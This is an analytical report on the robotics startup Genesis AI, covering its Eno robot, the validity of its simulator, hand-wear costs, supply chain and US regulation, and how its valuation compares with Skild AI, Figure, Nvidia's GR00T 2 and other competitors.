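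That last result matters because Genesis AI uses simulation to decide what data to collect. It changes one condition at a time, such as the lighting, the camera position or the wording of an instruction, and looks for the change that hurts the model most. In the REALM study's real-world trials, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new layouts. The REALM simulator reproduced that order, but in another simulator, VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance far more than unfamiliar objects. A company that relied on VLA-Arena could spend millions of dollars recording new layouts when data on unfamiliar objects would help more. Genesis AI's two published figures don't cover the use of its simulator to choose what data to collect.

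H2RBench also gives reason for caution about the company's training data. Adding human videos consistently helped robots put a mug on a plate, but it often made them worse at fitting a ring over a peg. The best method succeeded at the peg task in only about 35% of attempts. Those videos had no touch readings, so data from Genesis AI's gloves might work better, and a reliable simulator could test this cheaply.

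### What faster testing is worth

Genesis AI's full test involves hundreds of attempts at each of hundreds of tasks. The company estimates that this would take more than 200 hours with one operator and one real robot, but less than half an hour in simulation. The estimate for the real robot is probably low. Even 200 tasks with 200 attempts each would make 40,000 attempts, and a 200-hour limit would allow 18 seconds for each, including the time to put everything back. At a minute each, the attempts would take about 667 hours.

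Taking half an hour instead of 200 hours is a 400-fold gain, about a thousandth of the 430,000-fold figure in the 2024 announcement. Speed in a simple scene is a poor guide to the speed of a useful test, which also has to draw camera images and run the robot model. The company hasn't published how many chips its half-hour test needs, so the cost is unknown.

The simulator's direct saving is modest compared with a $500 million round. Testing ten versions of a model each week would take 2,000 hours on real robots, which would require 50 operators and 50 robots working 40-hour weeks. If an operator costs $100,000 a year and a robot costs $50,000–100,000, the testing would cost $7.5–10 million in the first year, at most 2% of the round.

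The time saved is worth more, although development as a whole doesn't become 400 times faster. Suppose training a new version takes two weeks. With one real robot, a 200-hour test adds five working weeks, so simulation cuts the cycle from seven weeks to two. With ten robots, the test takes half a week, so simulation saves only that much. The gain is therefore largest for a small company with few robots, such as Genesis AI in mid-2026, and shrinks as the company builds more.

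Simulation saves much less when a customer wants a guarantee. Badithela and colleagues developed a way to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones:

estimated success rate = average in simulation + average of (real result − simulated result) in matched trials

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of a large set of simulated trials, but in a smaller matched set it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 70% on the real robot. Subtracting that 8-point gap from 80% gives an estimate of 72%. Enough matched trials must be run on real hardware to measure the correction reliably. In experiments, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given level of confidence by only 20–25%. A factory that wants proof of 99% reliability will still need a lot of testing on its own production line.

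Competitors can use much of the same technology because the simulator is open source. Nvidia's researchers have also reported equally good results with a different system. Genesis AI keeps private its detailed matching of the simulator to its own robots and its collection of test tasks. Some of that work has to be redone whenever the hardware changes. The company published the validation study three weeks before it showed Eno. A new robot with different motors, cameras and delays would need a new comparison before anyone could assume that the 0.90 still applied.

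## Checking the robot, its customers and its supply chain

Eno, the robot Genesis AI showed on 16 June 2026, has two arms but no head or legs. Its body has three flat segments, which CNA compared to oversized playing cards, on a rotating wheeled base. The segments unfold to roughly human height for work and fold to about the size of a suitcase, according to The Indian Express' *Genesis AI bets against humanoid trend with general-purpose robot ‘Eno’*. An optional screen shows people nearby what the robot intends to do.

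Eno's hands are human-sized and have 20 degrees of freedom, like the hand the company presented in May. Genesis AI also describes their joints as "back-drivable", which means that pushing on a finger turns its motor backwards. Such a finger gives way when it bumps into a table, and its motor's effort roughly indicates how hard it is pressing. The hands are shaped like human hands because the training data comes from humans. In Journal du Net's *Théophile Gervet (Genesis AI)* (2026), Gervet said that if people had six fingers, the company's robots would too.

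### Wheels or legs

Nothing in the training data requires the robot to walk. Gervet told Journal du Net that the company chose wheels after many discussions with manufacturers, who preferred a robot that stays upright when it breaks down and runs longer on a battery. Staying upright is the stronger reason. Factories usually make a dangerous machine safe by cutting its power, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and may collapse onto the person who pressed the stop button.

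Vivian Sun gave a simpler reason in CNA's *French startup bets on non-humanoid design in crowded AI robot race*. She said that most industrial customers have flat floors and that legs would make sense only for uses such as climbing stairs.

Legs also help with kerbs, raised door sills and gaps at loading docks, and a walking robot can stand on a small patch of floor. A tall wheeled robot needs a broad or heavy base, or it can tip over when it brakes hard or lifts something heavy at arm's length. This may be a problem in a crowded laboratory, even on a flat floor.

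Wheels still look like the right choice for the first customers, which Genesis AI expects to be manufacturers, logistics companies and laboratories. The case for legs is stronger later in the company's plan, when it moves on to hotels and hospitals and then to homes and outdoor work. Gervet is open to other designs, and the company already has more in development. A walking robot could use the same hands and much of the same model, but the company would have to develop its balance and test the robot again.

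### Prototypes, trials and sales

There is good public evidence that prototypes of Eno exist, but little that customers have tested the robot and none that any have bought it.

| Stage | Public evidence by November 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 30 to 40 robots built | How many were in working order |
| Customer trials | A small number of robots with a few unnamed customers, and a testing partnership with LG CNS | Sites, tasks, results and whether anyone pays |
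| Sales | None disclosed | Price, orders and revenue |

The count of 30 to 40 comes from TechCrunch, as reported by Xataka. In June, Sun told Reuters that Genesis AI had built "dozens" of units and would scale up production in the second half of the year. "Dozens" should mean at least 24, so the company added at most 16 robots over the next five months, and perhaps hardly any. Some of the June units may have been early versions that it later scrapped, but production had clearly not scaled up by the time the investment was announced.

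Even if customers rented all 40 robots at $20 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, Genesis AI would take in only $1.6 million. Actual revenue is probably far lower, since only a few robots were with customers and the company also needs robots for its own development.

The Robot Report printed a picture, supplied by Genesis AI, of Eno moving boxes in a warehouse in Sunnyvale, California. The picture is evidence that the robot has worked outside a laboratory, but the caption doesn't name the warehouse's owner, who may not be a customer.

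The only named partner is LG CNS, the IT arm of the South Korean group LG. It is a systems integrator, a company that fits new machines into a customer's existing equipment, software and routines. A young robot maker needs one because factories won't buy a robot that can't receive orders from their stock systems or stop when the conveyor stops.

Genesis AI's *Partnering with LG CNS to Scale General-Purpose Robotics Across Enterprise Operations* (2026) sets out three phases. The two companies first assess LG CNS's customers, including other LG companies, to decide which jobs suit Eno. They then run a pilot to work out how to document a job, collect data on it, train the model further and check the results. Only then would they roll out robots widely, starting in the United States. The statement gives 2026 as the start of the work but no number of robots, price or minimum order.

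LG CNS spoke just as cautiously. Its chief technology officer, Park Sang-yeop, described the company's role as identifying innovative technologies and helping to apply them at scale (Shin, 2026, *LG CNS to Develop Commercial Model for General-Purpose Robots with Genesis AI*). In November CNA still described the partnership as a test.

The Korea Times reports that LG CNS also works with Skild AI, an American developer of robot models, and has built up a range of hardware including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots. An integrator earns money whichever robot its customer chooses, so the partnership shouldn't count as demand for Eno until LG CNS or one of its customers places an order. The partnership is still valuable because it gives Genesis AI access to real factories.

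### The June promise and the November timetable

In June, Genesis AI planned to "begin production and targeted customer deployments by the end of 2026". In November, Zhou said the company was testing a small number of robots with customers and expected a wider rollout in 2027.

The two statements are compatible because "targeted" could have meant a handful of sites. On a generous reading, the company had met the deployment half of its promise six weeks early. But if a deployment means a robot doing a customer's normal work for pay, without one of the maker's engineers beside it, nobody has reported that Eno does this anywhere.

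The part about production is harder to defend. Xataka reports that Genesis AI had chosen a company for series production of Eno but had not named it, which suggests that series production had not yet begun. Anyone who read the June announcement as a promise of commercial sales in 2026 would have expected them about a year too early. That delay is short for robotics, and a startup that had found its robots unready would be right to hold them back.

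eWeek's *Genesis AI’s Eno Robot Tests Whether Enterprise Bots Need Legs* (2026) listed what the company still had to disclose in June: named customers, a unit price, how much the robot can lift, safety validation and how reliably it runs through a full shift. LG CNS is a partial answer to the first item. The last one may be the most revealing, because Eno's hands wear out so quickly.

### The cost of replacing hands

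Zhou admitted that a hand lasts only a few weeks in regular use and that hardware was the company's bottleneck. Small hands are hard to make durable because a finger joint has to carry its load on tiny gears and bearings, while a shoulder joint can spread its load over large ones. A finger joint may also bend thousands of times in a shift. Engineers could normally make the parts thicker, but Genesis AI has little room to do so because its training method depends on a hand that matches a person's.

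The effect on a customer's costs is simple to calculate:

hand cost per hour = price of a pair ÷ working hours before replacement

Genesis AI has published neither figure. If a pair of hands costs $5,000, the higher price in the earlier budget, and lasts six weeks at 40 hours a week, the hands cost about $21 an hour ($5,000 ÷ 240). If the rest of the robot costs $80,000 and works 2,000 hours a year for four years, it adds $10 an hour. The total of $31 excludes electricity, other repairs, the labour of fitting new hands and the wages of anyone who supervises the robot.

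The table shows the same total for other prices and lifetimes.

| Hands replaced after | Pair costs $2,000 | Pair costs $5,000 | Pair costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 hours (3 weeks) | $27 | $52 | $93 |
| 240 hours (6 weeks) | $18 | $31 | $52 |
| 1,000 hours (6 months) | $12 | $15 | $20 |
| 2,000 hours (1 year) | $11 | $12.50 | $15 |

If the hands lasted six weeks and sold at the middle price, the customer would spend more than $40,000 a year on them, over half the price of the robot. The robot's slower pace raises the cost of its work further. In the May films it worked at 60–70% of human speed, so at 65%, work that takes a person an hour would cost $47 in robot time. If the hands lasted a year, the same work would cost $19.

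Running the robot for a second shift each day halves the body's hourly cost of $10, because the same purchase price covers twice as many hours. It doesn't reduce the $21 an hour for the hands if they wear out with use, since they would last three weeks instead of six. To bring the hand cost down to $2 an hour at $5,000 a pair, Genesis AI would need hands that last 2,500 hours, about ten times as long as in this example.

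The problem may be less severe than the arithmetic suggests. A technician might replace a worn finger or tendon instead of the whole hand, and early hardware often improves quickly once engineers see how it fails. A cheap gripper could handle a job that involves only boxes, but a customer with such a job would have less reason to choose Eno. The contract will also affect who pays for worn hands. If Genesis AI rents out its robots by the hour, it will bear that cost.

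Supply, as well as cost, could become a limit. A thousand robots on single shifts, each needing a new pair of hands every six weeks, would use about 1,400 hands a month. Linkerbot, a Chinese company that specialises in robot hands, was shipping a little over 1,000 units a month in June, according to The Next Web. Genesis AI would need to make hands faster than Linkerbot was shipping them just to keep a modest fleet working.

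### Where Eno is made

Reports from the day of the funding announcement differ on where this manufacturing will happen. Boursorama reported that production was then in China and that the company was considering moving it to Europe from 2027. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, wrote that Genesis AI was prioritizing the United States, with an American supply chain, American contract manufacturers (companies that build products to another company's design) and American customers, before expanding more broadly in Europe.

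The accounts are consistent about the present, because CNA didn't say where the existing robots came from, but they are harder to reconcile about 2027. The most likely explanation is that the company wants to assemble robots near their buyers, first in the United States and then in Europe, while China supplies the early units. Both statements would then be true but incomplete. Companies also tend to stress local jobs to local journalists, and Genesis AI has a French public bank among its shareholders.

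The company may also have been undecided. Boursorama described an option under consideration, and Reuters reported plans. Knowing the chosen manufacturer's name and location would answer most of the question.

An Eno assembled in California could still depend on Chinese parts. CNA reports that Genesis AI designs its own actuators, motors, gearboxes and hands and buys its computing chips from Nvidia. But a company can design a motor and have another company make it, and China produces most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which compact electric motors generally need. Where the hands are made may matter more to customers than where the body is made, because they would buy one body and dozens of hands over the robot's life.

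Moving production could also delay the timetable. Genesis AI would have to find suppliers, train staff and show that robots from the new factory behave like the earlier ones. It would be doing this in 2027, when it also hopes to supply many more customers.

### HSG and the split between American and Chinese investors

The company's other tie to China is HSG, which invested alongside American firms in both rounds. Chinese and American firms often used to invest together. Until recently, HSG was part of the American venture capital firm Sequoia, which announced in June 2023 that its American, Chinese and Indian businesses would separate.

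Both governments had made joint investing harder by then, and American rules have since tightened. The US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI since January 2025, and Congress wrote a broader version of the programme into law that December. American investors must notify the Treasury when they buy into a Chinese company that develops AI for controlling robots. Venture capital firms can avoid such questions by staying away from companies with Chinese connections. American startups also have reason to avoid Chinese money, which can bring a security review and deter government customers.

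Genesis AI may have wanted HSG as an investor because HSG knows Chinese suppliers, which would be useful to a company that builds its robots in China. Neither side has confirmed this. The size of HSG's stake and whether it has a board seat are also unknown.

### American rules that could apply

Some rules depend on who owns Genesis AI, and others on where its robots are made. The main ones are:

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | When it could affect Genesis AI |
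|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign investment | Law | A foreign investor gains control, or certain rights over sensitive technology |
| Treasury limits on investment in Chinese technology | In force | Chinese owners together hold at least half the company |
| Tariffs on Chinese goods | In force | The company imports robots or hands from China |
| Trade Agreements Act | Law | A federal agency makes a large purchase of robots |
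| Pentagon ban on listed "Chinese military companies" | Law, with a further stage due in June 2027 | A listed company manufactures Eno |
| American Security Robotics Act | Bill introduced in 2026 | A federal agency wants a robot from a Chinese maker |

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, carries out the security reviews. A 2018 law extended its powers to some minority investments in American businesses with critical technology. A small stake can qualify if it comes with a board seat, a role in important decisions or access to technical information that isn't public. Having a French parent company wouldn't exempt Genesis AI's Californian business from review.

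A purely passive stake would normally fall outside these powers, so HSG's rights matter more than its nationality. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the absence of news about a review proves little. CFIUS can impose conditions or require an investor to sell, even after a deal has closed, if the parties never obtained its approval. Losing HSG would do little damage to Genesis, which has many other backers, but a long review could delay a later sale or funding round.

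The Treasury's limits on investment in China are unlikely to apply to Genesis AI. They could apply if Chinese shareholders together owned at least half of the company, or if a Chinese subsidiary that developed AI accounted for most of the company's business. Hiring a Chinese factory to assemble robots wouldn't be enough to trigger them.

Tariffs are a more immediate cost. In 2018 the United States put a 25% tariff on many Chinese goods, including industrial robots. At that rate and the prices used above, the tariff would add $2.50 to each working hour for an $80,000 body and about $5 for replacement hands. Assembling the robot in the United States would save much less than a customer might hope if the hands still came from China.

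European production may not avoid tariffs either. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imported robots threaten national security, under a law that allows the president to tax imports from any country. Tariff rates change often, so anyone pricing Eno for an American factory will need the current ones.

The purchasing rules apply only to government business, so they won't stop a private warehouse from buying a robot made in China. For large federal purchases, the Trade Agreements Act generally requires goods made in the United States or in a country with a suitable trade agreement. France and South Korea qualify, but China doesn't, so Eno as built in 2026 would be hard to sell to a military depot or a veterans' hospital. Assembling it in France or the United States could solve this if the work there were substantial enough to change the product's legal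 origin.

The Pentagon's ban applies to companies it lists as linked to the Chinese military. Since June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign contracts with them, and from June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers either. HSG's investment wouldn't by itself put Genesis AI on that list, but Genesis AI could lose defence customers if it chose a listed manufacturer.

The American Security Robotics Act would go further by barring federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from Chinese makers. Congress passed a similar law for drones in 2023, which covers machines that Chinese companies either design or assemble. If the robot bill follows that model, an Eno built by a Chinese contract manufacturer could be banned from federal use despite its French and American design. Congress often adds such bills to its annual defence legislation,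 so this one could become law quickly, perhaps before Genesis AI finishes moving its production.

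## Comparing the price with those of other robot companies

Genesis AI had disclosed no sales of Eno when investors agreed to value the company at $3 billion, so they couldn't base the price on revenue or profit. They could have forecast the company's eventual value and worked backwards to a price today, but that price depends heavily on the return they want. A company that will be worth $25 billion in eight years is worth $5.8 billion today to an investor who wants 20% a year, but only $1.7 billion to one who wants 40%. Because these estimates vary so much, investors in young companies tend to look at what others have recently paid for similar ones.

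### Choosing comparable companies

The best comparison would be a company that sells the same thing to the same customers, is about as far along and raised money at about the same time. No robot startup matches Genesis AI on all of these. Physical Intelligence and Skild AI develop models for other companies' robots, which saves them the cost of building hardware. Figure builds complete robots, but its humanoids have legs. Sunday Robotics is closest in method. Its robot, Memo, has wheels and learns from data recorded by sensor gloves that people have worn in more than 500 homes, according to The Next Web. But Memo is for housework, while Genesis AI is starting with factories, warehouses and laboratories.

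The table is current as of early December 2026. The data for Figure and FANUC come from Activant Capital, the data for Physical Intelligence from Dina (2026), *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, and the data for Skild AI from Popa (2026), *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*. The share sold is the amount raised divided by the valuation, assuming each valuation includes the new money.

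| Company | Latest closed round | Raised | Valuation | Share sold | Robots | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 2025 | $1 billion | $39 billion | 2.6% | About 150 shipped by the time of the round | None at the time of the round |
| Skild AI | January 2026 | $1.4 billion | $14 billion | 10% | Hundreds, at more than 60 companies | $100 million a year, at the rate of September 2026 |
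| Physical Intelligence | 2026 | Not confirmed | $11.5 billion (in talks at about $20 billion in October) | Unknown | Supplies models for other makers' robots | None |
| Genesis AI | November 2026 | $500 million | $3.5 billion | 14.3% | 30 to 40 built, a few with customers | None disclosed |
| Sunday Robotics | By June 2026 | $165 million | $1.15 billion | 14.3% | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Generalist AI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
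| FANUC | Listed on the stock market | – | $36 billion in 2025 | – | More than a million installed | About $5.5 billion a year |

A $3 billion valuation would equal about $50 million for each of Genesis AI's roughly 60 employees, but coverage of the other rounds does not include headcounts for comparison.

Genesis AI's price looks low compared with Physical Intelligence's. Physical Intelligence was also founded in 2024 and has no revenue, yet its valuation is more than three times Genesis AI's, and in October it was discussing a round that would nearly double that valuation. Figure's valuation is 11 times Genesis AI's.

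Genesis AI's reported valuation looks high compared with Sunday's. It is three times as large, though the two companies have similar training methods. It also looks high compared with the $1.35 billion valuation of Humanoid, a British maker of factory robots. Humanoid announced its funding round two days before Bloomberg reported the Genesis AI talks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026).

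The Sunday and Genesis AI rounds are each for 14.3% of the company, so Genesis AI's valuation and the amount it is raising are both three times Sunday's. This fits Peter Walker's argument that a valuation often just follows from how much cash a company raises. Genesis AI's higher price doesn't necessarily mean that investors think its technology is three times as valuable. They may have accepted that building factory robots takes more money than Sunday had asked for.

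The fairest comparison may be with Skild AI a year and a half earlier, when The Information reported that it was close to raising $500 million at a pre-money valuation of $4.2 billion. HotNews.ro's *Un startup AI de robotică a ajuns să fie evaluat*, drawing on Bloomberg, gives its valuation in May 2025 as $4.7 billion. Skild AI was then about two years old, had raised the same sum that Genesis AI later sought, and was still about six months from its first commercial deployment. Genesis AI's pre-money valuation was 29% lower, which makes $3 billion look ordinary, or even slightly cheap. But Skild AI is an easy example to choose now that we know it went on to find customers. It also didn't have to pay for a factory.

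### What FANUC's ratio can and can't show

FANUC's market value was about 6.5 times its annual revenue in 2025. At that ratio, Skild AI would be worth $650 million instead of $14 billion, and Genesis AI would be worth nothing because it has no revenue.

The ratio of price to revenue doesn't work for comparing FANUC with a startup. FANUC is a mature company with profits, an established service business and fairly predictable sales, so its current revenue is a reasonable guide to its future, whereas a startup's price depends almost entirely on sales it hasn't made yet. If Skild AI's revenue tripled every year, it would take a little under three years to reach $2.2 billion, the level at which its $14 billion valuation would match FANUC's ratio. Liquidation preferences can also inflate a startup's headline valuation, but not FANUC's market value.

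A valuation-to-revenue ratio is more useful in reverse, to show how much a startup would have to sell to support its valuation. Activant Capital did this for Figure and found that, even at a generous 15 times the next year's revenue, the company would need revenue of about $2.6 billion a year. At an assumed rent of $1,000 a month per robot, Figure would have to rent out about 215,000 robots. Its factory has reached a rate of one robot an hour, which is 8,760 a year if it never stops. At that rate, building them all would take almost 25 years.

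By the same calculation, Genesis AI would need revenue of $233 million, which would take about 19,400 robots. At the higher rent of $20 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, it would need only 5,800. Neither rent would cover the cost of replacing the robots' hands, estimated earlier at $21 an hour, so a larger fleet wouldn't help justify the price until the hands last much longer.

### How much money is going into robotics

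Activant Capital puts investment in robotics startups at $23.2 billion for 2025, about 4.5% of global venture funding. By early in the second quarter of 2026, the year's total had reached $21.6 billion, or roughly 10%. The footnote for these totals cites a United Nations source on manufacturing jobs, which is probably a mistake. Activant credits PitchBook for other funding data, so these figures may come from there too. Activant also doesn't say whether it counts self-driving cars, which could change the total considerably.

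Companies raised almost a year's worth of funding in little more than three months, which shows, even as a rough measure, that raising money had become much easier. Genesis AI's round equals about 2% of that early-2026 total. The rise also weakens the comparisons in the table, because most of those rounds closed during the same surge in funding and their prices could all be too high.

### The investors' case

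Investors start from the shortage of workers. Charly Mwangi of Eclipse noted that even automated industries use few robots, and Activant Capital adds that factories worldwide employ about 450 million people but have about five million robots. American manufacturers have 380,000 unfilled jobs and may be short of 2.7 million workers by 2035. The 5,800 robots in the calculation above would be one for every 460 workers in that projected shortage, so Genesis AI wouldn't need to dominate the market to justify its price. It would still need robots that can do the jobs, and the size of the shortage doesn't affect whether they can.

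They also argue that hardware is becoming easier to make. Figure's factory went from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Cheaper hardware would help Genesis AI reach more customers, but it would also help competitors. Activant Capital warns that if a company's main advantage is its machine, a Chinese manufacturer will copy it at a fraction of the cost. It cites iRobot, which sold robot vacuums in large numbers and still filed for bankruptcy.

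The main argument for these valuations is that robot models improve predictably with more data, as language models did. The best-known evidence comes from Generalist AI, which in November 2025 announced a model trained on more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data. The company found that performance improved predictably with data and computing once models were large enough. Its next model, released in April 2026, averaged 99% success on several delicate tasks, compared with 64% for the first. It also folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help, which implies a true success rate above about 96% at this task, unless the company chose its best run.

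Generalist AI's dataset has since reached 500,000 hours and grows by 10,000 hours a week, mostly through cheap devices that people wear while they work. This supports Genesis AI's choice of method but also shows that Genesis AI, with 200,000 hours in May, did not have the most data.

In Skild AI's funding announcement, chief executive Deepak Pathak described a "data flywheel", in which every robot at work produces data that improves the model for all the others. His co-founder Abhinav Gupta is more cautious about the pace. Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, summarises his view as real progress that will arrive one deployment at a time. A flywheel would favour companies that already have customers, so Genesis AI would fall further behind Skild AI each month until it has robots in regular use.

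### The sceptics' case

Sceptics reply that very few of these robots are doing paid work. Activant Capital counted fewer than 400 units in use from the five most valuable Western makers of humanoids and robot models. Those companies had raised about $4.6 billion in total, or almost $12 million per robot in use. Tesla planned to build about 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and shipped about 150. Buyers in China received about 14,000 humanoids that year. The Next Web reported that only 23% of buyers there were satisfied, though it didn't name the survey.

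The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* observed that AI-powered robots struggled with simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables, while their developers had plenty of venture money. Those examples are less convincing now that Genesis AI's robot has sliced a tomato and bundled loose cables in recent demonstrations, although some steps in its cooking film failed about half the time.

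Skild AI has the strongest answer to the complaint about paid work. Popa reports that its customers grew from eight companies to more than 60 during 2026, and Pathak called this a move "from an era of demos to an era of deployments". If "hundreds of robots" means fewer than 1,000, Skild AI's revenue is over $100,000 a year per robot, far more than the $40,000 from renting a robot at $20 an hour on a single shift. The difference may arise because customers run the robots around the clock or also pay for installation and custom development. Skild AI also earned about $30 million in revenue in 2025, though its first commercial deployment came only around November of that year, so some of its income probably came from work other than running robots. Such income may not grow in the same way.

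Another objection is that if investors value Genesis AI by looking at Skild AI, and Skild AI by looking at Figure, one overpriced round can raise all the other valuations without anyone learning anything new about robots. Activant Capital thinks the market has probably already priced in the firm's optimistic forecast of $259 billion in robotics sales in 2030, compared with $153 billion in its central forecast.

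Activant also notes that Figure's $39 billion valuation is higher than Goldman Sachs's $38 billion forecast for the entire humanoid market in 2035. The comparison overstates the problem because it sets the value of a whole company against one year of sales. If Figure won a fifth of that market, it would sell $7.6 billion a year and be worth about $49 billion at FANUC's ratio. Even that wouldn't justify the price, because growth from $39 billion to $49 billion over ten years is a return of only about 2.4% a year, before any dilution.

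The history of self-driving cars supports both sides. Investors put tens of billions of dollars into them between 2016 and 2021. General Motors lost more than $10 billion on Cruise, Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo AI closed, and Uber spent $2.5 billion on its own programme before selling it. Waymo proved that the technology worked, but it took over a decade. Activant Capital concludes that today's robot valuations are bets on timing rather than irrational prices. A Genesis AI investor could be right about general-purpose robots and still lose money if they arrive five years late, or if another company builds them.

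### What Nvidia's GR00T 2 can do

That other company could be Nvidia, which presented GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026, eight days before Genesis AI announced its round. The model predicts video and robot movements together, and Nvidia trained it on 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, 10,184 hours from hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). Together, that is more than twice the total Genesis AI had reported in May. Nvidia has also published 100,000 hours of the video under a licence that allows commercial use, so any competitor can start with half as many hours as Genesis AI had, at no cost.

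Nvidia tested the model on 50 tasks the robot had never practised:

| Demonstrations per task | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, and the fine-tuning took about half an hour on a single gaming graphics card. In its own tests on new tasks, Genesis AI used 20–30 minutes of data for each task, though its tasks may have been harder. Nvidia selected the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already passed 80% after five demonstrations, so the 95% average was bound to be high, and a factory's own task might not have qualified.

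*Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) reports that an Nvidia model's average score on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% when the company increased the amount of human video in training from none to the full set. This is good evidence for the idea behind Genesis AI's data collection, and Nvidia has no reason to favor Genesis AI. It is less good for Genesis AI's exclusivity, because the improvement came from ordinary video without touch readings.

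For longer jobs, Nvidia adds a reasoning model that plans the steps and checks the results. With it, robots assembled three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts each, compared with 71 to 84 without it. They also plugged five network cables into a switch in 19 of 20 attempts. But the model can be slow. In a rubbish-sorting test, the robot waited an average of more than seven seconds between decisions.

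GR00T 2 doesn't yet process touch directly, and it sometimes misses small errors such as a half-turned screw. Even a 95% success rate would be a problem in a factory, since a robot repeating a one-minute job would fail three times an hour. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) lists Foxconn, Siemens and the laundry company Nexuni as trying out the model, but these early uses don't prove that it works reliably for months.

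### The terms of release

Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, promised to release the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) in December 2026, along with a smaller version and the method for transferring skills between robots. Anyone could then run and adapt the model on their own machines. Nvidia listed GR00T 2 among its open models again on 1 December.

The licence for GR00T 2 matters as much as its release, and Nvidia hadn't stated one when *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) covered the plan on 18 November. A ban on commercial use would protect Genesis AI from most of the competition, but it is unlikely because Nvidia released an earlier version, GR00T N1.7, in April with a licence for commercial production (Nvidia, 2026).

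Nvidia can afford to give models away because it sells the chips that run them, as Infobae's *Nvidia lanzará en 2027 Nemotron 4, una IA de código abierto* (2026) explains. It has also invested in Genesis AI and Skild AI, but these investments are weak evidence that a proprietary model will beat a free one, since Nvidia can sell chips either way.

### Competition from general models and available parts

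Developers of language models are also moving into robotics. Huxiu's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026) describes robot startups as caught between Nvidia's free models and general ones such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on 42 simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 27.6% for the previous version. Anthropic also showed it controlling a real robot manipulating a Rubik's cube, six months after Genesis AI demonstrated its own model with one.

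General models are still slow. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8% of tasks in another simulated test but took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action, too slow to catch a slipping egg. For now, such models are better suited to planning while a faster model moves the hands. Developers can also adapt Physical Intelligence's models, which the company opened in October, for their own robots.

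A competitor can buy much of the hardware too. *I Am GR00T* describes an Nvidia reference robot that combines a Unitree body with five-fingered Sharpa hands that sense touch. GR00T 2's training data includes recordings from Sharpa hands and from the Wuji hands that Genesis AI reportedly used in its films. Tianji Intelligence (2026), which built a two-armed robot for Nvidia's demonstrations, has shown a prototype hand specified to last a million grasps when holding nothing. At one grasp every ten seconds, that would be about 2,800 hours, enough to solve the cost problem with Genesis AI's hands, but real loads would wear the hand out sooner.

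GR00T 2 weakens the case for paying for a proprietary model, especially for simple jobs with grippers. How much this hurts Genesis AI depends on what its customers pay for. Activant Capital assumes that a robot model alone could earn about $500 a month per robot, or $6,000 a year. Companies that sell only software could lose all of that to a free alternative. A Genesis AI customer would save the same $6,000 but might still spend more than $40,000 a year on hands, plus the cost of the robot and of fitting it into a production line.

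Genesis AI could use GR00T 2 if the free model proved better than its own. Its $3 billion valuation would then depend on the matched glove and hand, the touch data and the control software. Those are harder for competitors to obtain than a free model, but the company has published less evidence for the hand than for its own model.
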